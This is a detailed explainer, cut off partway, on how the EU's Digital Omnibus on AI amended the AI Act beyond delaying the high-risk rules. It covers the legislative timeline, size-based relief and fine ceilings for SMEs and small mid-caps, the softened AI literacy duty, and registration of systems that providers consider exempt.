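# How the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the EU AI Act, apart from the delay to the high-risk rules

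## What is the Digital Omnibus on AI, and how did it become law?

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union law that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, then had to agree on the final wording. They adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. These are the first amendments to the AI Act since its adoption in 2024, as Ombudsman Malta pointed out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force with renewed focus* (2026).

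The omnibus is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and on 2 August 2028 for those classed as high-risk because of their place in a regulated product (Annex I).

The rest of the regulation is less familiar and harder to follow, because the text changed a good deal before it was adopted. Parliament and the Council reversed some of the Commission's ideas, narrowed others and added several of their own. Most topics therefore have three versions to compare: the AI Act as it stood in 2024 (the 2024 text), the Commission's proposal, and the Act as it now stands (the adopted text).

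### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. For example, the European Commission's guide *Scope and objectives* classes the developer of a CV-screening tool as a provider and a bank that uses the tool as a deployer. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they put their systems on the EU market.

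The Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, which determine what providers and deployers must do. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The European Commission's page *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices, including the one on sexual imagery that the omnibus added. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The third level covers systems that need only some transparency. For instance, people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which carries no additional duties of this kind.

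A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Whether a system falls under the list depends on the purpose the provider intends it for. A provider can exempt a system in one of these areas by concluding that it poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

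An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product laws. It qualifies if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI-based medical software is a typical example. Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them caused much of the trouble in the negotiations. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the rules take effect only through the product law itself.

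The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before selling the system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets all these requirements. In some cases the provider can do this itself, and in others it needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated to do the job.

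The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many different systems. Providers must document these models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce those risks. The omnibus leaves these duties unchanged, but it changes who supervises the systems that companies build on the models.

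National market surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems and can order fixes, withdrawals and fines. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and some AI systems. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

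### Why the Commission wanted to change it

In the EU, an omnibus is a package of proposals that amends several existing laws at once. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission had put forward ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The packages followed two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and a declaration in Budapest in November 2024 that called for a "simplification revolution". The AI amendments belong to the seventh package. Its other parts, on data law and on digital wallets for businesses, were still before Parliament when it voted on the AI amendments.

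The general push to cut regulation would probably have reached the AI Act sooner or later. But in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission also gave reasons specific to the Act. The most concrete was that the technical standards were late.

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without them, each company and each authority that checks it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate robustness means. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to write the standards. Slides in the files of the Council of the EU give the original deadline as April 2025, later replaced by August 2026,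 whereas the Commission gives a deadline of August 2025. On either account the work ran late. The slides put the first deliveries in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, while the high-risk rules were due to start applying that August.

Even a finished standard does not help a company immediately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the standard against the Act, and that the presumption of conformity applies only after a reference to the standard is published in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. The standards bodies were worried enough to change their own procedure. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the consultation on its draft had gone well, and would leave any comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

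Some governments were also late and had not yet named the national authorities that would enforce the Act or designated the notified bodies that would certify systems under it. Without a notified body, a provider that needs an outside assessment cannot get one.

The Commission's remaining reason was feedback from companies and others in consultations. It received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that ran from 16 September to 14 October, and 106 from a panel of SMEs. The spring consultations were about the Commission's AI adoption strategy, the Cybersecurity Act and a data strategy, with questions on simplification attached, and the call for evidence covered the whole digital package, so the totals don't show how many respondents complained about the AI Act, or about which article. The Commission reported broad agreement on simpler application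 of "some of the digital rules" and some disagreement over the more tailored measures. It published the proposal five weeks after the call for evidence closed, with an estimate of the savings but no impact assessment.

The weak consultation record matters more for some parts of the omnibus than for others. Late standards and missing authorities are good reasons to postpone the rules that depend on them, but much weaker reasons to change a duty to train staff or to stop requiring providers to register certain systems. For such changes, the Commission had to rely mainly on the complaints and its own view of what was proportionate.

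### From proposal to law

The omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council can each amend a Commission proposal but must adopt the same text. The Council agreed its position first, on 13 March 2026, as CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain, reported in *El Consejo acuerda una postura para simplificar las normas sobre inteligencia artificial*. This became its mandate for talks with Parliament. The Commission had proposed nothing on AI-made sexual content, but the Council's mandate already contained provisions on it, according to *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

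Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved a joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its amendments, summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, included a ban on "nudifier" systems, a stricter test for the use of sensitive data, and lighter AI Act obligations for products that already have their own safety laws.

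Talks broke down in late April over the treatment of AI in regulated products, but negotiators from the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. According to Euronews (2026), supporters called the deal a pragmatic fix, while critics called it a concession to Big Tech.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Opposition had hardly grown since March, but more than seven times as many members abstained. The two members who had steered the law through Parliament described it differently in statements that Parliament published in *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and stressed the cuts in red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed legal certainty and said that the Act's architecture was intact.

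The Council approved the regulation on 29 June. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. EU laws enter into force on the twentieth day after publication unless they set another date. This one did so on the third day because most of the AI Act was due to start applying on 2 August.

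### The other changes at a glance

The proposal would have amended two laws, the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation regulation. The adopted regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation, which Parliament and the Council added. The table leaves out the high-risk delay and smaller technical corrections. A small mid-cap enterprise (SMC) is a company that has outgrown the SME definition but has fewer than 750 staff. A sandbox is a controlled setting where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision.

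| 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler documentation and lower fine ceilings for SMEs | Same relief for SMCs | Same relief for SMCs, except on fines for banned practices |
| Simplified quality management for microenterprises | For all SMEs | For SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Duty on providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy | Encouragement by Commission and governments | Duty to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
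| Registration of Annex III systems that providers consider exempt | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive data for bias checks by high-risk providers | By all providers and deployers, where necessary | By all providers and deployers, where strictly necessary |
| Broad definition of "safety component" | No change | Narrower definition |
| Machinery in Annex I, Section A | No change | Machinery in Annex I, Section B |
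| No mechanism for setting aside duties that product law already covers | No change | Limits on such duties through delegated acts |
| No single application for notified bodies | Single application where product law provides for it | Single application where product law provides for it |
| Mandatory template for monitoring plans after sale | Guidance only | Guidance with a voluntary template |
| National sandboxes by 2 August 2026 | Same date, plus an optional EU sandbox | 2 August 2027, plus an optional EU sandbox |
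| Real-world testing outside sandboxes for Annex III systems | Also for Annex I products | Also for Annex I products, with national frameworks for Section B |
| AI Office powers over systems built on the provider's own model | Exclusive powers, also over AI in very large platforms and search engines | Exclusive powers over both groups, with exceptions for the first |
| General market surveillance powers for the AI Office | Details in a later implementing act | Detailed powers in the Act itself |
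| No specific ban on AI-made sexual imagery | No change | Bans covering non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| No grace period for marking AI-made content | Until 2 February 2027 for existing systems | Until 2 December 2026 for existing systems |

### What applies now and what waits

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of their providers and deployers. Most of the changes elsewhere in the Act have taken effect. The new literacy duty, the wider permission to use sensitive data and the single application for notified bodies already apply. The AI Office's new powers, the wider rules on real-world testing and the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT,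 warned readers not to overlook the transparency duties. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, when the grace period for marking AI-made content ended.

The changes to the postponed sections take effect on the high-risk dates. They include simplified technical documentation for smaller companies, quality management proportionate to a company's size, and the new rules in Article 6 on which components count as safety components. A few other changes already apply but have little practical effect so far. One is the shorter registration form. The registration duty is outside the postponed sections, but it concerns systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), which does not apply until December 2027. Another is simplified quality management for SMEs, because the duty it simplifies has not started.

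Several other changes depend on further work by the Commission or governments. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt the delegated acts that limit duties overlapping with product law, and each member state must have a sandbox running, alone or jointly with others. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027. Machinery has already moved to Section B of Annex I, but the AI requirements that the Commission must write into the Machinery Regulation need not apply until 2 August 2028.

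## Which companies get lighter duties, and how much lighter?

The omnibus lightens some duties for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps (SMCs), the next size up. SMEs already had some relief under the 2024 text and now get a little more, while SMCs had none and now get much of what SMEs have. Most of the relief is for providers of high-risk systems, who must still meet all the requirements for those systems but can do so with less paperwork. The lower fine ceilings apply to deployers as well as providers.

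### Who counts as small

The 2024 text gave relief to SMEs but did not include the term in its list of definitions. The adopted text defines SMEs and SMCs in Article 3 by referring to Commission recommendations from 2003 and 2025, respectively. To qualify as either, a company must stay within the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
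|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap (SMC) | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The first three categories together make up the SMEs. The SMC limits come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

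A company must also count the staff and finances of related companies. Under the 2003 recommendation, a stake of 25% or more usually makes two companies partners, and each adds a proportionate share of the other's figures to its own. If one company controls the other, typically through a majority of the votes, the two are linked, and each adds the other's figures in full. A 20-person AI developer owned by a multinational is therefore not an SME.

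The SMC limits in the AI Act may soon differ from those in other EU laws. In June 2026, negotiators on a separate package agreed to define SMCs as companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either up to €200 million in turnover or up to €172 million in assets, as Regulation Tomorrow reported in *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). Parliament adopted the regulation in that package on 24 November, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*, but the Council still had to approve it. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) lists data protection, capital markets and batteries among the areas affected. The AI Act is not on the list, and its SMC definition still refers to the 2025 recommendation. A company with 900 staff could therefore become an SMC under data protection law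 while remaining a large company under the AI Act.

### The jump at 250 employees

Before the omnibus, a company that outgrew the SME definition had the same duties under the AI Act as the largest multinationals. The Commission calls this kind of jump in duties a "cliff-edge" and argues that it can discourage companies from growing, according to Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*.

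In recital 6 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU make the same case for the AI Act. They describe SMCs as faster-growing, more innovative and more digitised than SMEs, but with similar difficulties with administrative work. They want companies to move smoothly from one category to the other. Most of this reasoning comes from the proposal, but Parliament and the Council added that relief should extend to SMCs only "where appropriate" and without weakening the Act's level of protection. That caution mainly affected the rules on fines.

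The jump certainly existed in the law, but there is less reason to think the AI Act's high-risk duties were already holding companies back, because they have not yet started to apply. The argument rests on experience with other laws and on the general point that a company with 300 staff has a smaller legal department than one with 30,000.

### Documentation and quality management

The technical documentation for a high-risk system must cover the items in Annex IV of the Act, such as how the system works, how the provider developed and tested it, and how the provider manages its risks. Under Article 11(1), SMEs could already provide this information in simplified form. The omnibus gives SMCs the same option, as the Commission had proposed.

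A company that chooses this option must use a form designed by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it when they assess the system. Otherwise, a notified body could insist on the full documentation and the company would gain nothing. The form still has to cover all the items in Annex IV, so the saving will depend on how much detail the Commission asks for under each one.

The second relief concerns the quality management system, the set of written procedures through which a provider controls matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. The 2024 text of Article 17(2) already required these procedures to be proportionate to the provider's size. The Omnibus adds that this applies "in particular" if the provider is an SME or SMC, which changes little. An SMC can now point to the explicit mention of its category if an assessor asks for too much, but the same paragraph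 still requires the rigour needed for the system to comply.

Article 63 goes further by letting some companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The 2024 text limited this to microenterprises with no partner or linked companies. The Commission's proposal extended it to all SMEs and dropped the condition about related companies. Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but restored the condition. Recital 28 still describes the relief as open to "all SMEs", which is wrong for any SME with a partner or linked company. SMCs do not get this relief.

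The condition excludes some quite small companies. If one 40-person company owns another of the same size, their combined staff of 80 is well below the SME limit, so both can be SMEs and use the simplified documentation form. But neither can use simplified quality management, because they are linked. A start-up with a large corporate investor may also be excluded. Venture capital is less likely to exclude a company, since the 2003 recommendation allows venture capital funds and some other investors to hold up to half of a company without becoming its partners, provided they do not control it.

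Companies cannot plan around either simplification until the Commission produces the form and the guidelines on quality management. The regulation sets no deadline for either. In November 2025 the Commission listed the guidelines as still in preparation and left the form off the list. It is unclear whether either has come out since. The underlying duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the delay does no immediate harm, but providers need time to set up their procedures before then.

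National authorities may also give SMCs tailored advice, the Commission must pay particular attention to their needs when it writes guidelines, and SMCs get priority access to any sandbox that the AI Office sets up. They do not get the reduced conformity assessment fees that Article 62 provides for SMEs, because the omnibus did not change that article.

### Lower ceilings for fines, with one exception

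Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information. For SMEs, the cap has always been the lower of the two figures at all three levels.

The Commission proposed to treat SMCs exactly as it treats SMEs. Parliament and the Council agreed only in part. The new Article 99(6a) gives SMCs the lower maximum fine for ordinary breaches and misleading information, but not for banned practices.

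Take an SMC with a turnover of €120 million and an SME with a turnover of €40 million. Their maximum fines are as follows.

| Type of breach | SME, all three texts | SMC, 2024 text | SMC, proposal | SMC, adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €2.8 million | €35 million | €8.4 million | €35 million |
| Most other breaches | €1.2 million | €15 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
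| Misleading information | €0.4 million | €7.5 million | €1.2 million | €1.2 million |

For an ordinary breach, the SMC's ceiling falls from 12.5% of its turnover to 3%. Companies with a turnover above €500 million already faced a 3% ceiling, because 3% of their turnover is more than €15 million. The 2024 rule was therefore harsher on mid-sized companies, relative to their turnover, than on the largest ones, and the omnibus corrects this for SMCs.

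The correction leaves a jump in maximum fines at each end of the SMC category. If the SME in the example grew to 250 staff with the same turnover, it would become an SMC. Its maximum fine for an ordinary breach would stay at €1.2 million, but its maximum for a banned practice would rise from €2.8 million to €35 million. At the upper end, if a company with a turnover of €150 million grew from 749 to 750 staff, its maximum fine for an ordinary breach would rise from €4.5 million to €15 million. At least for SMEs, the change is not immediate, because they lose their status only after exceeding the limits for two accounting years in a row.

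These figures are maximums, and authorities can impose much smaller fines. Under Article 99(1), governments must consider the interests and economic viability of SMEs when they impose penalties, and the omnibus extends this to SMCs. This requirement also covers fines for banned practices, so an SMC is unlikely to face anything near €35 million except in a very serious case. The AI Office must apply the same ceilings when it fines companies under its supervision. But fines for providers of general-purpose AI models come under Article 101, which has no lower ceiling for small companies.

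### How many companies benefit

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, estimated that extending simplified quality management would help about 7,000 SMEs. The Commission started from about 1.57 million SMEs above micro size, of which 13.5% use AI. It assumed that a third of these users also develop AI, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of those developers. The number should be lower under the adopted text, because the estimate included SMEs with partner or linked companies. The Commission did not estimate the value of this relief in euros.

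It expected the simplified documentation to help 1,250 of about 38,000 SMCs. It assumed that this documentation would cut the €8,000 in documentation and information costs for each high-risk system by a quarter, or €2,000, saving €2.5 million a year in total.

The figure of 1,250 companies does not follow from the Commission's inputs. The Commission assumed that 41% of SMCs use AI, which is the rate for large companies, and then applied the same assumptions as for SMEs. That gives about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million a year. Leaving out the 41% gives almost exactly 1,250, so the Commission may have skipped that step. With either figure, the saving is a very small part of the total promised for the omnibus.

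Companies above the SMC limits get no relief based on size, though they benefit from other changes, such as the softer literacy duty. EUbusiness counts 43,420 companies in the EU above the SME limits, of which about 38,000 become SMCs. That leaves fewer than 5,500 companies, out of almost 26 million, that the AI Act treats as large. Some of these are among the most important developers and users of AI, and the count excludes companies based outside the EU.

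### Company size and risk

One objection to this kind of relief is that the AI Act is meant to regulate according to risk, and the risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool is harmed just as much if the company that built it has only 30 employees. Company size is an especially poor guide to harm in software because a small developer can sell the same tool to hundreds of employers.

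The main argument for lighter duties is that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget, because much of the work is the same whether a company sells one system or fifty. The Commission gave this as its reason for expecting SMEs and SMCs to benefit most from simplification. If the burden drives small companies out of high-risk uses, their customers will have to buy from a few large suppliers, whose systems are not necessarily safer.

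The relief for documentation and quality management seems easy to defend, because a small provider still has to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, and the Commission's guidelines must not lower the level of protection. A short form could leave an assessor with too little information to notice a problem, but nobody can judge that risk without seeing the form.

SMEunited, which represents crafts and small enterprises, warned the Commission in May 2025 that the new SMC category must not harm SMEs, microenterprises in particular, or compromise the funding set aside for them, as La Rocca reported in *EU revises enterprise categories, SMEunited fears repercussions for SMEs* (2025). The warning was about the category in general. Under the AI Act, a simpler form for SMCs takes nothing away from SMEs, but the two groups would most likely compete for access to advice and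 sandboxes, where SMCs now have a claim to the same limited staff time.

The fine ceilings are harder to justify. By keeping the €35 million ceiling for SMCs, Parliament and the Council accepted that size should matter less when the Act bans a practice outright. Yet they left the lower ceiling in place for SMEs, whatever the practice. A company with a turnover of €2 million that sells a banned system faces a maximum fine of €140,000. That may deter a company with other products to protect, but probably not one whose whole business is the banned system. For such a company, an order to withdraw the product is likely to matter more than the fine.

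## What must organisations now do about their staff's AI literacy?

The omnibus has softened Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, for organisations of every size. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. They no longer have to aim for a "sufficient" level, and they do not have to guarantee what any individual knows. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on them altogether.

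The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The duty applies whatever the system's level of risk, so it covers an office that drafts letters with a chatbot as well as a company that builds medical software. It also extends to contractors and others who work with AI systems on the organisation's behalf. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026) points out that even a freelancer who uses a chatbot for client work counts as a deployer.

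The duty is therefore one of the most widely applicable in the Act. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU companies with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The Commission counts about 1.65 million companies of that size, so roughly 330,000 of them would have the duty.

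### The three versions of Article 4

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Commission and member states | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure AI literacy | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
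| Level of literacy | Sufficient, as far as possible | Sufficient, but only as the aim of the encouragement | No specific level for any individual |
| What the measures must take into account | Staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected | Same | Same |
| New official guidance | None | None | Practical examples from the Commission and recommendations from the AI Board |

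The 2024 version of the literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025. The Commission had not proposed the duty it was trying to remove. Parliament and the Council had added it during the negotiations on the original Act.

Clemens quotes a description of the latest change as turning a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. This is roughly right, though the old duty never required organisations to guarantee a result. Under the 2024 wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy only "to their best extent". In its 2025 questions and answers on the article, the Commission also told organisations that they did not have to measure their employees' knowledge.

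Organisations must now take AI literacy measures that suit their staff, their systems and the people those systems affect. Under the 2024 text, an authority could ask whether staff knew enough about the systems they used, but the omnibus removed that test.

### An example: a hiring tool in a 40-person company

Suppose a company with 40 staff buys an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Two people in human resources run the tool, four managers use its rankings to decide whom to interview, and a freelance recruiter helps in busy months. The company is a deployer, and all seven people use the tool on its behalf.

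A training session of a few hours would probably satisfy the duty, provided it covered this particular tool. The seven would need to learn what the tool bases its rankings on, what mistakes it tends to make, how it might disadvantage some groups of applicants, and when to overrule it. Article 4 requires the company to consider the people on whom it uses the system, who in this case are the applicants. The company should also train new managers when they join, and update everyone if the tool changes substantially. The other 34 employees need no training on the tool, though any who use other AI systems at work should get some guidance on those.

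According to Clemens, the Commission's questions and answers, updated on 27 July 2026, confirm that organisations can keep an internal record of training and other guidance. Nobody has to sit an exam or obtain a certificate. A dated note of who attended, what the session covered and why this company chose that content should be enough.

The company would breach the duty if it gave staff logins without any other support. Circulating only the manual would be risky too. The Commission warned in 2025 that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. That advice concerned the old wording, but a manual alone is still not adapted to what its readers already know. A general course on writing prompts would also be a poor choice, because it would not help staff judge a ranking of applicants.

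The three versions lead to different results if one of the managers attends the training but still treats the rankings as final. Under the 2024 text, an authority could have argued that this manager's literacy was insufficient, and the company would have had to reply that it had done its best. Under the adopted text, the manager's misunderstanding is not a breach in itself, although the company's measures would be harder to defend if it noticed the problem and did nothing. Under the proposal, the company could have skipped the training without breaching Article 4.

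Interface recommends more than the law requires. It divides staff into three tiers by how they work with AI, and puts people who operate or oversee recruitment tools in the top tier. For them it recommends a documented competence assessment, with a review at least once a year or whenever the system changes.

National market surveillance authorities began supervising the duty on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect. No authority therefore had to decide what "sufficient" meant during the almost 18 months that the old wording was in force. Clemens reports that, according to the Commission, enforcement is more likely if an incident can be traced to a lack of training. The Commission also says that national authorities could impose penalties for breaches of Article 4. The AI Office can impose fines for breaches of any provision involving the systems it supervises.

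### Why the Commission wanted to remove the duty

In its proposal, the European Commission argued that the duty was ineffective because a "one-size-fits-all" solution did not suit every provider and deployer. It also said that the duty burdened smaller companies in particular, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it.

The first argument is weak, because the 2024 text already required each organisation to adapt its measures to its own staff and systems. The complaint that the duty was vague is more convincing. At a meeting with the Commission in September 2025, businesses and others said they did not know what the duty required. Market surveillance authorities would have had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a sufficient level of AI literacy.

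The evidence on costs came mainly from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, which had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. The European Commission received 44 responses, though not everyone answered every question. In the survey, 54% (which matches 20 of 37 answers) said that uncertainty about Article 4 had caused them extra costs, even though they were already taking measures on AI literacy. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000.

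These figures are weak evidence about small companies. Almost half of the respondents had more than 750 staff, and the Commission noted that a training duty costs larger companies more. Smaller companies may still pay more in proportion to their size, but the figures do not show this.

To estimate the savings, the Commission assumed a much lower average of up to €1,000 per company, or as much as €222.75 million a year across 222,750 companies. It also assumed that the duty on companies would disappear, so the saving under the adopted text should be smaller.

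### The objections and the compromise

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended keeping the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers. They said that any new task for the Commission and governments should "complement, not replace" it.

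Parliament's version would also have kept a duty on companies to promote AI literacy among their staff. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, welcomed this but objected that other amendments weakened parts of the Act that matter for workers' safety. The European Trade Union Confederation wanted a separate law on AI at work, including a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* criticised the weakening of the literacy duty as part of a wider attack on the Commission's plans.

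BDA's *Position paper on the Commission proposal* (2026), from Germany's main employers' confederation, argued that the proposed wording would have no binding legal effect and would hardly be felt in practice. The BDA therefore wanted to go further than the Commission, deleting Article 4 entirely and promoting skills through programmes outside the law. It was probably right about the practical effect, since the proposal only required the Commission and governments to encourage companies, which left companies with no duty to breach.

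The compromise gives the data protection authorities most of what they asked for, because the new public tasks come on top of the duty on companies. But that duty is now weaker than the duty to *ensure* literacy that they wanted to keep. The unions can still point to a binding duty on employers, although a worker would struggle to use Article 4 to demand training to a particular standard. The BDA did not get the duty deleted, but employers no longer have to meet a required level of literacy.

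The European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted much of the Commission's case about the burden. In recital 8, they replaced the "one-size-fits-all" argument with the view that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every organisation. The new wording deals with only part of the complaint about vagueness, because companies no longer have to guess what level is sufficient but still don't know how much effort is enough.

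Another argument for dropping the target is that, without a reliable test for the workplace, an authority would have had trouble proving that an employee's AI literacy was insufficient. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that researchers had designed the validated tests for students and the general public, and had checked few of them beyond basic validity. Interface therefore also advises against introducing certificates, which could encourage box-ticking and untested courses.

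### Help from the Commission and the AI Board

The Commission and member states must now help organisations, especially SMEs, to meet the duty. The Commission must use its online information platform for the AI Act to publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These recommendations are for the Commission and governments, so most employers will notice them only indirectly, for example in the public training on offer.

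The regulation sets no deadline for the examples or the recommendations, and it is unclear whether either had come out by December 2026.

Organisations can already use the Commission's questions and answers and its repository of AI literacy practices, which data.europa.eu says the Commission compiled through two surveys. But following a practice in the repository does not guarantee compliance, according to STM's *Living repository to support AI literacy and AI Act compliance*. The new examples should be more useful to a small company because they must show how to comply with Article 4, rather than just what other organisations do.

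The Board must take European competence frameworks into account. Recital 8 mentions DigComp, which covers the digital skills of citizens in general, and a framework for primary and secondary schools. The Commission and the OECD launched the schools framework on 18 June 2026 (Sheridan, 2026, *New AI Literacy Framework*). Neither framework is specific to the workplace, so the Board or individual employers will have to work out how they apply to particular jobs.

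### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The company with the hiring tool will also have a stricter duty from December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III start to apply. Tools that rank job applicants are on that list, and Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. The omnibus keeps this requirement, so the company must then ensure that whoever oversees the tool is competent to do so, rather than only offer training.

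The Commission cited this requirement when it proposed to remove the general duty. But its proposal would also have postponed the high-risk rules, possibly until December 2027. Until those rules applied, the Act would not have required deployers to train anyone, including staff who use AI to select job applicants or assess loans. Even after that, Article 26(2) would not have covered people who use ordinary chatbots at work. Parliament and the Council avoided both gaps by keeping a general duty.

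## Must a provider still register a system that it considers not high-risk?

Yes, but the public entry is now shorter. If a provider decides that a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk, it must still register the system in an EU database before selling it. It no longer has to summarise its reasons in the entry or list the countries where the system is available. The Commission wanted to drop registration for these systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it.

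### How a provider exempts its own system

Read literally, Annex III would cover many harmless tools, such as those that handle routine paperwork in hiring or in a benefits office. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also be intended for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples below come from recital 53 of the 2024 text.

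- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is a check on whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
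- Preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the files.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. The tool described in the previous section, which ranks job applicants, does this, so it is high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision.

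The omnibus changes neither the four conditions nor the rule on profiling. It does narrow the definition of "safety component", but that change concerns AI in products.

The provider applies the test to its own system and doesn't need an authority's approval in advance. If it concludes that the system is exempt, the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply. A market surveillance authority that later disagrees can use Article 80 to order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

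### What the provider must do in return

The 2024 text attached two duties to the exemption. Under Article 6(4), the provider had to document its assessment before selling the system and give it to national authorities on request. Under Article 49(2), the provider also had to register itself and the system in the EU database. The entry had to include the nine items listed in Section B of Annex VIII.

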